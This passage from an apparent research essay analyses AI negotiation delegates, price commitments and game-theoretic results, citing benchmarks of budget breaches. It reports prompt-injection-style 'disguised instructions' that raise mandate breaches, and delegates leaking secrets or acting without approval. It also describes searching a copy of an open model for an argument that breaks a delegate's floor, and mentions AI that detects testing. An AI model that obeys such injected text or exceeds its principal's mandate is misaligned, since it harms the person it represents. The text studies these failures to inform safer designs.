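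A delegate's prompt is hidden in much the same way. If Li's result carries over, an owner with a firm delegate gets only the terms that the softest delegate on the market would get. Publishing information about delegates would help her only if it ruled out the softest ones. Li makes this point about credit ratings, where each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its rating band. By the same logic, if a label certified that a delegate kept its floor in at least 95% of tests, a delegate that kept it in 99.9% would get no better terms than one that kept it in 95%.

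In bargaining, unlike in Li's loan, a buyer can test the delegate before agreeing, as long as the offer stays open. Premise 1 therefore needs a small correction. It should require the buyer to expect, by the time he decides, that the delegate will hold firm. Repeated refusals can convince him of this.

### The same buyer against a stronger seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same buyers, with the same limits, against a weaker and a stronger seller. The buyers negotiated over 128 products from Amazon price data, each with a private budget and at most six turns. The buyer stated its price in a fixed format as well as in words, so the researchers could detect any offer that breached its budget.

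Each buyer faced two sellers, Qwen3-30B and the much more capable GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The researchers also trained one copy of Qwen3-30B as a buyer, rewarding it for the share of the surplus it won and penalising it for exceeding its budget.

| Buyer | Exceeded budget against Qwen3-30B | Exceeded budget against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 10.35% | 32.40% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.10% | 0.00% |
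| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.78% | 1.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00% | 0.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 1.56% | 2.70% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.20% | 1.20% |

The untrained Qwen3-30B broke its budget three times as often against the stronger seller, GPT-5.4, a difference far too large to be chance. This is clear evidence that one model's robustness depends on its opponent. The trained copy, with the same number of parameters, almost never broke its budget against either seller. Four of the other five buyers also broke their budgets more often against GPT-5.4, but each increase is small enough to be chance.

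GPT-5.4 may have won simply by refusing to lower its price, leaving an eager buyer no way to reach a deal except by overspending. The comparison does not show that it argued better. Another of the study's experiments suggests the same explanation. When the researchers told the Qwen3-30B seller to be stubborn and refuse nearly every offer, the untrained buyer's average score was −0.37, lower than its −0.27 against GPT-5.4. A failed negotiation scores zero, so only budget breaches and badly formatted replies can push the average below zero. A weak seller with a one-paragraph instruction to be stubborn therefore seems to have done about as much damage as a strong one. A seller that begged for a higher price did less damage, and the untrained buyer's breach rate was only 7.8%.

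*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) is a benchmark that separates the counterpart's language from its price concessions. It tests 17 openly available models as they negotiate refunds, bills, rents and sales for a simulated principal, while a fixed program sets the counterpart's offers. In four versions of each situation, the counterpart follows the same concession schedule as a cooperative counterpart and differs only in its language.

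| What the counterpart added | Change in the share of negotiations with a breach |
|---|---|
| A false claim that the offer will expire | +1 point (could be chance) |
| An invented legal or policy limit | No change |
| A pretext for asking for private information | +4 points |
| A disguised instruction to the delegate | +16 points |

Breaches here include revealing the principal's secrets, acting without a required approval, and accepting a price beyond the limit. Two common sales tactics had almost no effect. The most effective message was text disguised as a command the delegate should obey, rather than an argument. So language can lead a delegate to break its mandate, but the result gives little support to the idea that better reasons do it.

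Neither study varies the counterpart's skill at arguing while keeping everything else the same. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated counterpart that would make this possible. A program chooses every price and decides when to accept, and a language model only writes the messages. Researchers could swap that model for a stronger one without changing the offers. If breaches then became more common, premise 2 would have direct support.

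### Whether capability brings the right skill

The best-known evidence that more capable models are better at overcoming resistance comes from computer security. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that success in adversarial tests of a model's safeguards rose with the attacker's capability lead over its target, except for some early models with heavy safety training.

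This may not carry over to bargaining. An attacker can start again after each refusal and needs to succeed only once, while a buyer who pushes too hard may lose the bicycle to someone else. A safeguard also requires the target to judge whether a request is harmful, and a harmful request is easier to disguise than an offer below a $90 floor. A capable counterpart also may not use the information it has. Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers that understood the buyer's priorities profited little from them.

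The trained Qwen3-30B is a more direct counterexample. Across the 128 products, it scored 0.77 as a buyer against the Qwen3-30B seller, where 1 means winning the whole surplus every time. Against the same seller, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 0.40 and an untrained 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.11. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained model scored 0.41 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.18. A firm that wanted a persuasive buyer would have done better with the small trained model than with the most capable general model in the comparison.

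Training also developed firmness and bargaining skill at different speeds. The model stopped exceeding its budget within the first few rounds of training. It took about 60 rounds to learn to bargain, and for part of that time it opened so low that sellers kept walking away. This suggests that a developer can make a delegate firm without first making it skilled at bargaining. The trained model had practised only against Qwen3-30B, yet it kept to its budget against GPT-5.4.

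General capability also does not seem to protect a delegate from every kind of pressure. Liu found that larger models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families tended to act without approval less often but to follow disguised instructions more often. With only five or six sizes in each family, none of these trends was statistically significant.

Premise 3 is therefore the weakest of the three as stated. It becomes more plausible if "capability" means how well the buyer's delegate presses its counterpart and how well the seller's delegate resists pressure. General ability contributes to both skills, but training can change either one without changing the model's benchmark scores much.

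### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows what relative robustness would cost. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that the probability that the seller's delegate holds at $90 is

1 / (1 + e^−(2 + d − a))

where d is the capability of the seller's delegate and a is that of the buyer's. One unit of capability multiplies the odds of holding by about 2.7. If the delegate holds, the buyer pays $90 and the seller gains $30. If it gives way, the price falls to $70 and she gains $10. Her expected gain is $10 plus $20 times the probability of holding.

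| Buyer's lead (a − d) | Probability of holding | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.98 | $29.60 |
| 0 | 0.88 | $27.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | $24.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | $20.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | $12.40 |

With equal delegates, the seller can expect $27.60, $7.60 more than from an equal split. Against a counterpart two units stronger, she gains nothing on average from the floor, and against an even stronger one she would do better to agree to $80 at the start. A delegate with an absolute robustness of 0.88 would earn $27.60 in every row.

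The formula uses d and a only as a difference, so it assumes that commitment depends on the gap between delegates. It illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The untrained Qwen3-30B buyer kept to its budget in about 90% of negotiations with a copy of itself and 68% of those with GPT-5.4. The formula gives 0.88 for equal delegates and falls to 0.68 when the counterpart is about 1.3 units stronger. It cannot describe the trained version of the buyer, which kept to its budget almost every time against both counterparts.

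The $70 price also matters, because if a delegate that abandoned its floor still got $80, the seller could never do worse than an equal split. Using $70 assumes that a buyer who has talked the delegate out of its floor will push the price below the midpoint. That is plausible if the delegate's only other instruction is to reach a deal, but nobody has measured how far prices fall once a delegate abandons its floor.

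The model's largest omission is that talks can break down. In the model, a buyer who fails to move the delegate always pays $90, but a real buyer may leave, and the seller then gains nothing. With equal delegates, the seller's advantage over an equal split disappears if buyers walk away from about 29% of the negotiations in which the delegate holds firm. Firmness also lost deals for the trained Qwen3-30B, which reached agreement in 92% of negotiations with the weaker seller but only 75% with GPT-5.4. The model also leaves out the buyer's prior beliefs, other buyers interested in the bicycle, and future dealings in which a reputation for firmness would help.

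### Limits outside the model

The main objection to the argument is that a principal need not rely on the language model to keep a limit. Suppose the owner's delegate can discuss any price, but a separate program completes the sale only if the price is at least $90. The program compares two numbers and never reads the buyer's messages, so no argument from the buyer's delegate can get it to accept less. Premise 2 is therefore false for this limit, and the limit's robustness is absolute.

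*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) applies this idea to every offer as well as to the final limit. Its system negotiates for a freight broker, who wants to pay a trucking company as little as possible. A formula raises the broker's offer each round from a minimum towards a target. With a minimum of $2,000, a target of $2,060 and ten rounds, for example, the offer rises by $6 a round. The language model, if the broker uses one, only puts the numbers into words. The broker can therefore switch to a cheaper model without changing a price, and instructions hidden in a trucking company's message cannot reach the part of the system that sets prices.

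On completed deals, the formula saved the broker 69% of the range between the highest and lowest acceptable prices, while a 20-billion-parameter model that set prices freely saved 64%. But the formula completed fewer deals with difficult trucking companies. Because it ignores threats, it also ignores signs that the other side really is about to leave. Against simulated companies that barely moved from their opening price, the formula reached agreement 4.4% of the time and the model 32.9%. When failed negotiations count as zero savings, the two are nearly equal across all types of company, at about 0.44 for the formula and 0.45 for the model.

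Other systems use code mainly to stop a negotiation from going badly wrong. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), fixed rules determine when to accept and when talks have stalled, which caps the cost of a negotiation whichever model writes the messages. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks for less capable models because those models accepted loss-making contracts.

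However, software can enforce only what the principal can state in advance. A profit check for Liang and Xu's buyers would need a forecast of demand as well as a price. If the buyer's delegate supplies that forecast after talking to the seller, a persuasive seller can influence the forecast and therefore the check. The same problem arises if a second language model does the checking. *Constitutional Gating* reports that a model acting as judge missed violations of a rule about wording, and concludes that a plain text-matching rule would have been cheaper and more effective.

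A hard limit also loses the principal some deals when she does not know what the other side can pay. Suppose half of all buyers value the bicycle at $100 and half at $80. A program with a hard limit of $90 earns the owner $30 from each buyer in the first group and nothing from the second, or $15 on average. A flexible delegate that split the gains equally with every buyer would earn $20 from each buyer in the first group and $10 from each in the second, also $15 on average. The hard limit is better only if more than half of the buyers value the bicycle at $100.

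She could lower the software floor to $60 so that she never loses a worthwhile sale. But then the program protects her only from selling at a loss. The price can still end up anywhere from $60 to $100, depending on the delegate's judgement.

Liu tested a guard of this kind on Qwen3.5-9B. The code blocked agreements that broke the principal's limit or lacked a required approval.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
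|---|---|---|
| Agreed to terms beyond the limit | 4% | 0% |
| Acted without a required approval | 12% | 2% |
| Revealed private information | 54% | 57% |
| Got the right result with no breach | 30% | 33% |

The guard nearly eliminated unauthorised deals but did not stop the delegate from revealing secrets, because it did not read messages. The small improvement in the last row could be due to chance.

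One such secret is the principal's limit. Liu's benchmark includes a simple rule-based delegate that won 70% of the available surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit, every deal the delegate made landed exactly on that limit, leaving no gain. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated counterpart exploits such information more than most current models do. But it shows that a delegate can lose all the gain above a limit enforced by software without ever violating that limit.

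The trained Qwen3-30B also kept to its budget without exception against both sellers, but the terms it won within that budget depended on the seller. Its average score fell from 0.77 to 0.41 when the seller was GPT-5.4. Some of the drop came from failed negotiations and the rest from worse prices.

Even the freight formula is vulnerable in this way, although it has no judgement to influence. It concedes on a schedule, so a trucking company can gain by waiting and doesn't need a more capable model to do so. The broker saved 81% of the price range against companies that conceded steadily, but 67% against those that hardly moved until the last few rounds.

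A generous spending limit can weaken a buyer's delegate in bargaining, as it seemed to in the simulated market. Zhu and colleagues warn that a delegate that takes its budget from the customer's account balance could make richer customers overpay repeatedly. No seller could push the delegate past a payment cap set at that balance, but the cap would not save the customer any money.

Enforcing a limit in software also does not automatically make it visible to the buyer. A $90 floor that the buyer cannot verify protects the owner but does not give her the full benefit of commitment. A marketplace could solve this by confirming to buyers that its software will reject anything below $90. The owner would have to choose the published number carefully, because a verified $90 floor could raise the price, but revealing that she would accept $60 would invite an offer of $60.

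### Counterparts that are unknown or improve later

The owner has to set the part of a mandate that depends on the model without knowing what her delegate will face. If three quarters of buyers have delegates equal to hers and one quarter have delegates two units stronger, her expected gain in the illustrative model is $25.70. But this average assumes buyers arrive at random. If the buyers with stronger delegates look for sellers they expect to outmatch, she will meet more of them and her average will move towards $20.

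One way to prepare for the worst case is to tell the delegate to treat every counterpart as hostile. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a counterpart presses a delegate for information or concessions, along with instructions for resisting that tell the delegate it cannot trust anything the other side claims. When Liu gave these instructions to Qwen3.5-9B, the delegate revealed less and acted without approval less often, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. The principal loses these deals even when the counterpart is harmless.

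The gap between delegates can also change after an owner commits to one. An owner who lists her bicycle when most buyers use delegates like hers may expect a gain of $27.60. If a buyer then switches to a model two units stronger, her expected gain falls to $20, even though her delegate and its instructions haven't changed. A bicycle seller can reconsider within days, but a company may deploy the same purchasing delegate for a year. The buyer has an advantage because he can choose his model after learning which one the seller uses.

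The owner could respond by changing the mandate during the negotiation, but a delegate may not follow the change. In 30% of the situations in Liu's benchmark, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements the 17 models reached afterwards, 13% satisfied the old limit but not the new one. Software avoids this problem because the owner can replace one number with another. To keep the commitment credible, the program could let her raise the floor at any time but lower it only after the listing expires.

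She can also combine the two kinds of limit. Suppose her prompt tells the delegate not to accept less than $90, and software rejects anything below $80. A buyer who talks the delegate out of the $90 floor then gets the bicycle for $80 instead of $70. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before and again assumes every negotiation ends in a sale.

| Buyer's lead | $90 in the prompt only | $90 in the prompt, $80 in software | $90 in software |
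|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $27.60 | $28.80 | $30.00 |
| 2 | $20.00 | $25.00 | $30.00 |
| 4 | $12.40 | $21.20 | $30.00 |

With the $80 backstop, an upgrade on the buyer's side can still reduce the owner's gain on a completed sale, but not below $20. The $90 software floor removes any dependence on the buyer's model, but she risks losing every buyer who would have paid $85. How much she should leave to her delegate therefore depends on whether she is more uncertain about what buyers can afford or about how capable their delegates will be.

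## When a simpler delegate can commit better

Suppose the bicycle's owner delegates to a short program instead of a language model. The program accepts any offer of at least $90 and refuses anything lower. Its only input is the amount offered, so it cannot read a message about a cracked frame or the benefits of a quick sale. A buyer who knows this does best to offer $90, and being more capable only helps the buyer work that out sooner.

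The owner may even prefer a capable buyer, because a delegate that doesn't understand the rule might offer $80 several times and leave, and then she earns nothing.

The program gives its owner bargaining power because its rule cannot change, the buyer knows the rule, and she set it before he committed to anything. If he had already published a program that never pays more than $70, her $90 rule would lose her the sale, and she would do better with a program that accepts $70.

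Low intelligence is not one of these conditions. Schelling's argument about agents implies that a brilliant delegate with no authority to go below $90 would have the same effect. Removing language from the negotiation is not enough. When Liang and Xu let their models exchange only numbers, the differences between vendors persisted, since the models could still choose to concede.

Game theorists have studied what happens when players of unequal ability meet, and their theorems show more exactly when the simpler side benefits.

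### A limited player against an unlimited one

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) analysed a game that two players repeat forever. One player can use any strategy, but the other has to use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state.

The theorem requires the machine to be strongly connected, meaning that it can get from any state to any other. Under that condition, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative against every such machine. The player spends the early rounds learning how the machine behaves and then plays the best response to it. Any payoff lost while learning doesn't matter, because only the long-run average payoff counts.

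Gilboa and Samet showed that in some games the weaker player can use the existence of this strategy to "blackmail" the unlimited player, whom it appears to help.

A weekly version of the bicycle sale shows how. Each week a shop offers the same buyer a bicycle that costs it $60 and is worth $100 to him. The shop's machine asks for either $70 or $90, and at the same time the buyer names the most he will pay. They trade at the asking price if he named at least that much. Suppose the machine always asks for $90. An unlimited buyer learns this and settles on paying $90, since he then gains $10 a week instead of nothing. The shop's owner can predict this, so she chooses that machine and earns $30 a week.

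The buyer would do better if he could commit to never paying more than $70. The owner would then choose a machine that asks for $70, and he would gain $30 a week. But a dominant strategy is only the best response to whatever machine she has already chosen, and once she has chosen the $90 machine, he does worse by refusing to pay. She can set the terms because he will adapt to any machine.

Requiring the machine to be strongly connected rules out permanent retaliation. Suppose one machine stops selling forever if the buyer's first bid is $70, and another does so if it is $90. No first bid is right against both, so no strategy is dominant. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies vengeful. They extend the theorem to all finite automata by giving the unlimited player a grace period and then comparing only strategies that made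 the same moves during it.

Blackmail also requires both sides to have something to lose. Gilboa and Samet proved that in a repeated zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the amount it could guarantee itself against any opponent. The $90 machine gets more than its security level because a buyer who holds out against it gives up his own $10.

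### How much larger a machine must be

All real delegates are limited, some more than others. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, calculated how much larger one machine must be than the other before the extra size helps its player in a repeated zero-sum game. Both players choose a machine, possibly at random, and the payoff is again the long-run average. The limits apply to the machines, not to the people choosing them. Ben-Porath compares this to people using computers to carry out their strategies, and a principal choosing a delegate is in a similar position.

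In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins $1 from the other if the coins match and loses $1 if they differ. If both choose at random, each breaks even on average, so the value of a single round is zero. A player whose machine has only *n* states can toss a coin *n* times and build the machine to repeat that sequence forever. The opponent does not know the sequence, even if they know how it was chosen.

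In Ben-Porath's main theorem, one player's machine has *n* states and the opponent's has *Q*(*n*), where *Q*(*n*) is at least *n*. If ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* approaches zero as *n* grows, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. Every polynomial satisfies this condition, so a machine with *n*² or even *n*¹⁰ states gains almost no advantage over one with *n* states once *n* is large enough.

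The result changes if the larger machine has exponentially more states, at least *n*^(*cn*) for some constant *c*. It can work out which machine it faces and play the best response from then on. The smaller player gets only what it could guarantee without randomising, which in matching pennies means losing every round.

The machine in Ben-Porath's proof has *n* times as many states as there are possible *n*-state opponents. In matching pennies, it has 256 states to beat every two-state machine, 52,488 to beat every three-state machine and about 16.8 million for every four-state machine. The proof shows only that this many states are enough, so a smaller machine might also work. Ben-Porath also notes that Lehrer found a similar threshold for players limited by how many past rounds they can remember.

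These theorems do not favour the simpler player. In matching pennies, it only avoids losing, and it does so because its coin tosses make it hard to predict. The $90 program, by contrast, benefits its owner only if the buyer can predict it. The number of states in a machine is also a poor guide to a language model's benchmark score or its skill at arguing, so the threshold cannot be used to judge whether a particular capability gap is large enough to matter.

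Ben-Porath extended the main theorem to games in which both players can gain. With two players and the same condition on size, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set for players without limits. In a weekly bicycle sale where the two sides can name any price, almost every average price between $60 and $100 therefore remains possible. Neither a moderately larger machine nor a smaller one guarantees its owner a better price.

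### When the buyer can read the program

The $90 program works only if the buyer knows its rule. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models such knowledge. In its games, one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, for instance by running a copy of its source code. The simulating player learns exactly what the other will do and plays the best response.

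Knowing more can leave the simulator worse off. Suppose the seller chooses between a program that accepts any offer of at least $70 and one that accepts any offer of at least $90, while the buyer prepares a single offer. The table shows what each side gains.

| | Program accepts $70 or more | Program accepts $90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer offers $70 | Buyer $30, seller $10 | No deal |
| Buyer offers $90 | Buyer $10, seller $30 | Buyer $10, seller $30 |

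If the buyer cannot read the program, the seller does at least as well with the $70 rule whatever he offers. He can therefore expect that rule and offer $70, which earns him $30. If the seller knows that he will read the program, she chooses the $90 rule instead, and he earns $10, which is $20 less than if he could not read it.

He cannot avoid this loss just by deciding not to look. The seller would have to believe that he won't, and once she has chosen the $90 rule, not looking does not improve his options. Kovařík and colleagues give an abstract game with a similar structure, in which simulation can reduce the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1 and raise the other player's from 1 to 2, even though simulation is free and voluntary. They also prove that in a zero-sum game, simulation never hurts the simulator and never helps the simulated player.

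Simulation can also help both players when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal. In the paper's main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000 in profit, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could instruct it to take the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to steal the money, so she keeps it in the bank.

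Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to test a copy of the system first. In the new equilibrium, she runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the test cost only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time, but Alice would still test five times out of six. How often she tests depends on what Bobble stands to gain by cheating, which the price of the test does not affect.

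Apart from a technical condition about ties, the general theorem requires only that the simulated player's best public commitment would leave both players better off than any ordinary equilibrium. If simulation takes few enough resources, the game then has a new equilibrium in which both do better than in any of the original ones. The theorem does not guarantee that they will reach it. In the example, it is still an equilibrium for Bobble to cheat and Alice to keep her money in the bank.

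These results suggest an advantage for simple delegates, because a buyer can read a one-line program with almost no effort. Such a program also reveals little that its owner would want to keep secret. In another of the paper's examples, one partner in a startup protects her savings with a password. If the other partner could easily predict the password, he would steal the money, so she would turn down the project and both would be worse off. The bicycle's owner needs to keep her $60 reservation price secret, and the $90 program doesn't contain it, but a language model's prompt might.

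Kovařík and colleagues note that simulation could fail in practice if the other party supplies fake source code or changes the code after sharing it, or if a capable AI system recognises that it is being tested. They assume that the simulator predicts the exact action, including the result of any random choice. But a buyer who runs a copy of a language model may learn only how often it concedes, because most models choose their words partly at random.

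The assumption that the simulator always plays the best response matters most for bargaining. It means a buyer who sees the $90 rule always pays. But a buyer with a reputation to protect might refuse and lose $10 today so that future sellers don't try the same thing.

### What a fixed rule gives up

The advantage of a fixed rule also shrinks if both sides can use one. Suppose the seller and the buyer each choose between a rigid program and a flexible delegate, without seeing the other's choice. The seller's program accepts nothing below $90 and the buyer's pays no more than $70. A rigid program facing a flexible delegate gets $30 of the $40 surplus, two flexible delegates get $20 each, and two rigid programs get nothing.

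This is a version of the game of chicken. It has two equilibria in which only one side is rigid, either the seller or the buyer. If neither side can tell which of these to expect, they may end up in a third, where each chooses the rigid program half the time. A quarter of the sales then fail, and each side gains $15 on average, less than the $20 each would gain if both delegates were flexible.

If one side can read the other's program, they can avoid the collision, but the side that reads gets the worse deal. Kovařík and colleagues show that if the simulator receives even a small subsidy for simulating, the only equilibrium in games like this is the one that favours the player being simulated. The buyer would read the seller's rule and pay $90. He would therefore rather publish his own rule first, and the seller has the same incentive. The theorem assumes which side can read the other, so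 it does not show which side would publish first.

A program that negotiates only on price also misses better deals. The spare lock is worth $5 to the seller and $25 to the buyer, but the $90 program cannot suggest adding it or handle a buyer's request for it, so the two sides miss out on $20 of possible surplus. If they had added the lock for $15, each would have gained another $10.

The owner could partly solve this with a rule that covers both items. Suppose her program accepts any deal that leaves her at least $30 better off, given that the bicycle is worth $60 to her and the lock $5. The program still cannot look for a better arrangement, but a capable buyer could find one by asking for both items and offering $95. She would gain the same $30, while his gain would rise from $10 to $30. The program would keep its commitment, but the buyer would take all the extra value. To get a share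 of it, the owner would have had to think of the lock herself and demand more for the pair.

This approach becomes harder with more terms. A contract with ten terms and three options for each has 59,049 possible versions, not counting price. An owner can score them all with a formula, but she has to specify how much she cares about each option. A flexible delegate could ask her when something unexpected comes up.

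A hidden rule has no commitment value unless the buyer can discover it. With a simple price rule, he can raise his offer a few dollars at a time until the program accepts. More complicated rules can be practically impossible to discover. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for this game that defects until the opponent plays one particular sequence of moves. With 21 states, the machine can require a sequence of 20 moves, and whatever strategy the opponent uses, there is some such sequence it will not try in the first million or so rounds.

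Simplicity therefore helps a commitment by making the rule easier to discover, but the buyer also needs to know that the rule will not change. Twenty refusals at $80 are good evidence of what the program does today but weaker evidence of what it will do after the owner has gone a week without a sale.

### Simple delegates and weak ones

The theorems assume that a simple player does exactly what its owner built it to do, but a weak language model usually doesn't. The $90 program has two possible responses, and its owner chose when it gives each one. A weak model can respond in as many ways as a strong one but is worse at choosing among them. The untrained Qwen3-30B, for example, often overspent against GPT-5.4.

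Making a weak model perfectly consistent would not solve the problem. A language model that always picks the likeliest next word, and can take in only a limited amount of text, is technically a finite automaton too. But the buyer's best response to it may be to send whichever message gets it to sell for $60 rather than $90. If a delegate always gives in to the same argument, its predictability has no commitment value for its owner.

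A buyer could look for that message in private. If the seller's delegate runs on an openly available model, the buyer can download a copy, guess roughly what the prompt contains and try many arguments before contacting the real delegate. Suppose one argument in 200 works on the copy, and any that does also works on the original. A buyer who tries 1,000 independent arguments then has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The same search would be useless against the $90 program, because no message can change how it compares two numbers. Being easy to simulate therefore helps a delegate that will hold firm, but it makes a delegate that can be persuaded easier to exploit.

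Capable models can also be firm, as GPT-5.4 was about its budget. Low capability helps a principal only when it makes the delegate predictably firm, and weak general-purpose models seldom are.

A principal can also have firmness without giving up capability. If the owner puts a published $90 limit outside a capable model, the buyer faces the same choice as with the number-only program, and the model can still notice that he wants the lock. The number-only program is still easier for the buyer to check, because it makes a single comparison. With the combined system, he also has to check that the model can't get around the limit.

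## Whether principals are pushed to buy the strongest delegate

A seller's $90 price floor enforced in software holds no matter which model the buyer uses. But the outcome of anything she leaves to her delegate's judgement can still depend on both models, so she and the buyer each have a reason to pay for a better one. If each side's gain comes out of the other's share, two upgrades may cancel out and leave both principals with only the cost. A better delegate would then be a positional good, one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have.

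### The upgrade as a game

In Anthropic's Project Deal, the same item sold for an estimated $2.68 more when the seller had Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and $2.45 less when the buyer did. Suppose both principals start with Haiku and each can switch to Opus for $1 per deal. The table shows what each gains or loses compared with a deal in which neither switches.

| Who upgrades | Seller | Buyer |
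|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Seller only | +$1.68 | −$2.68 |
| Buyer only | −$2.45 | +$1.45 |
| Both | −$0.77 | −$1.23 |

Upgrading makes the seller $1.68 better off whatever the buyer does. If he keeps Haiku, she gains $1.68 instead of nothing, and if he upgrades, she loses $0.77 instead of $2.45. Upgrading likewise makes the buyer $1.45 better off whatever the seller does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both upgrade, the price rises by only $0.23, and each ends up worse off than if neither had upgraded.

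The same thing happens at any cost between $0.23 and $2.45. Below $0.23, both still upgrade, but the seller makes a small net gain because the higher price more than covers her cost. Between $2.45 and $2.68, only the seller upgrades. At $2.50, for example, she gains $0.18 and the buyer loses $2.68. Above $2.68, neither side upgrades.

The $1 cost is invented, and the real one depends on what vendors charge. At $2.40 each, both sides would still upgrade. Together they would pay $4.80 per deal, nearly a quarter of the mean price in Project Deal, to move the price by 23 cents. A vendor without rivals would have reason to charge each side about $2.40, but competition should keep the charge closer to the cost of running the model.

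The estimates are also imprecise. If the true effects are near the bottom of their plausible ranges, about $0.30 for sellers and $0.50 for buyers, a $1 upgrade would not be worth the price for either side, and there would be no dilemma. The $0.23 difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

The charge for a stronger model matters less in larger deals. Nobody has measured whether the advantage grows in proportion to the sale price, but if it does, a 1% advantage on a $25,000 car is worth $250, probably far more than it costs to run any current model for one negotiation. Both sides would then almost certainly upgrade, though each would waste only a small part of the amount at stake.

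### Lawyers in the same position

Economists have found a similar pattern among people who hire human representatives. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) studied New Jersey wage disputes that went to final-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a settlement and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. It found that each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, although hiring lawyers left the two sides jointly worse off. The paper reports similar evidence from other kinds of dispute, including child custody cases in California.

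Final-offer arbitration fits the buying game unusually well. The arbitrator always chooses one of the offers, so for a given pair of offers, anything that improves one side's chances reduces the other's by the same amount. If both sides hire lawyers of equal skill, their chances return to where they started and both lose the fees. In an open negotiation, by contrast, delegates can add useful terms or fail to reach a deal, so if both principals upgrade, their combined loss could be smaller or larger than the fees.

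### When one side wins the race

The buying game assumes that an upgrade is worth the same whether or not the other side has upgraded. Anthropic's regression estimated one effect for sellers and one for buyers, so it cannot test this assumption. The assumption failed in Liang and Xu's pairings of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. Upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained a buyer only 2.7 percentage points of the surplus when the seller already had GPT-5.2. The same upgrade gained a seller 6.7 points against a buyer with GPT-5-mini and more against a buyer with GPT-5.2.

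With these figures, the seller upgrades at any cost below 6.7 points of the surplus, whatever the buyer does. The buyer can predict this, so he upgrades only if the cost is below 2.7 points. When both upgrade, the seller's share is 4 points higher than at the start, which more than covers her cost. The buyer loses those 4 points and also pays for his upgrade.

If the cost is between 2.7 and 6.7 points, the buyer does better to keep the weaker model and lose 6.7 points. The seller therefore benefits from the race whenever the cost is low enough for her to enter it. In the simulated market with nine models, capability also helped sellers more than buyers. Neither study covers enough kinds of bargaining to show how common this is, but where it holds, the pressure to upgrade moves money from buyers to sellers instead of making both worse off.

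### Upgrades that help both sides

An upgrade is only partly positional if stronger delegates also complete deals that weaker ones miss. Suppose that in the $1 buying game, two Opus delegates create extra value in each deal and split it equally. The seller then breaks even if the extra value is $1.54, and the buyer breaks even if it is $2.46, which is about 12% of the mean price.

Project Deal shows little sign of a benefit that large, because Opus users may have taken their extra deals from Haiku users. Liang and Xu's results are more encouraging: pairs of flagship models created more of the possible surplus and never agreed to a loss-making contract. Avoiding such contracts benefits a firm even if every counterpart has upgraded too.

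A delegate can also benefit people on the other side who have none. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player privately valued the colours differently. On each turn, one player proposed an exchange and the other two could accept or decline. In one of their three games, players could let an AI delegate based on Gemini 2.5 Flash take their turn. When some did, the surplus of players without assistance rose by 21.6%.

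The researchers attribute this gain to better proposals, which gave everyone more good trades to choose from. In the buying game, one side's upgrade instead costs the other up to $2.68. The chip game leaves more room for mutual gain because two players who value the colours differently can both profit from an exchange. The chip-game study also compares AI delegates with people, so it does not show that replacing a weak delegate with a strong one would help the counterpart. It does show that the harm in the buying game comes from haggling over a price, and that using a capable delegate need not cause such harm.

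### Full information and missed trades

Strong delegates can also leave less total value to divide. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in three kinds of market, varying what each delegate knew about the others while keeping the models and rules the same. In the main experiments, every delegate in a market ran on the same model.

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time and cannot revise it. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. With coarse information, each delegate knows how the buyers rank by value and how the sellers rank by cost. With full information, it also knows the exact amounts. The table shows, for five of the models, how much of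 the possible gain from trade they achieved.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
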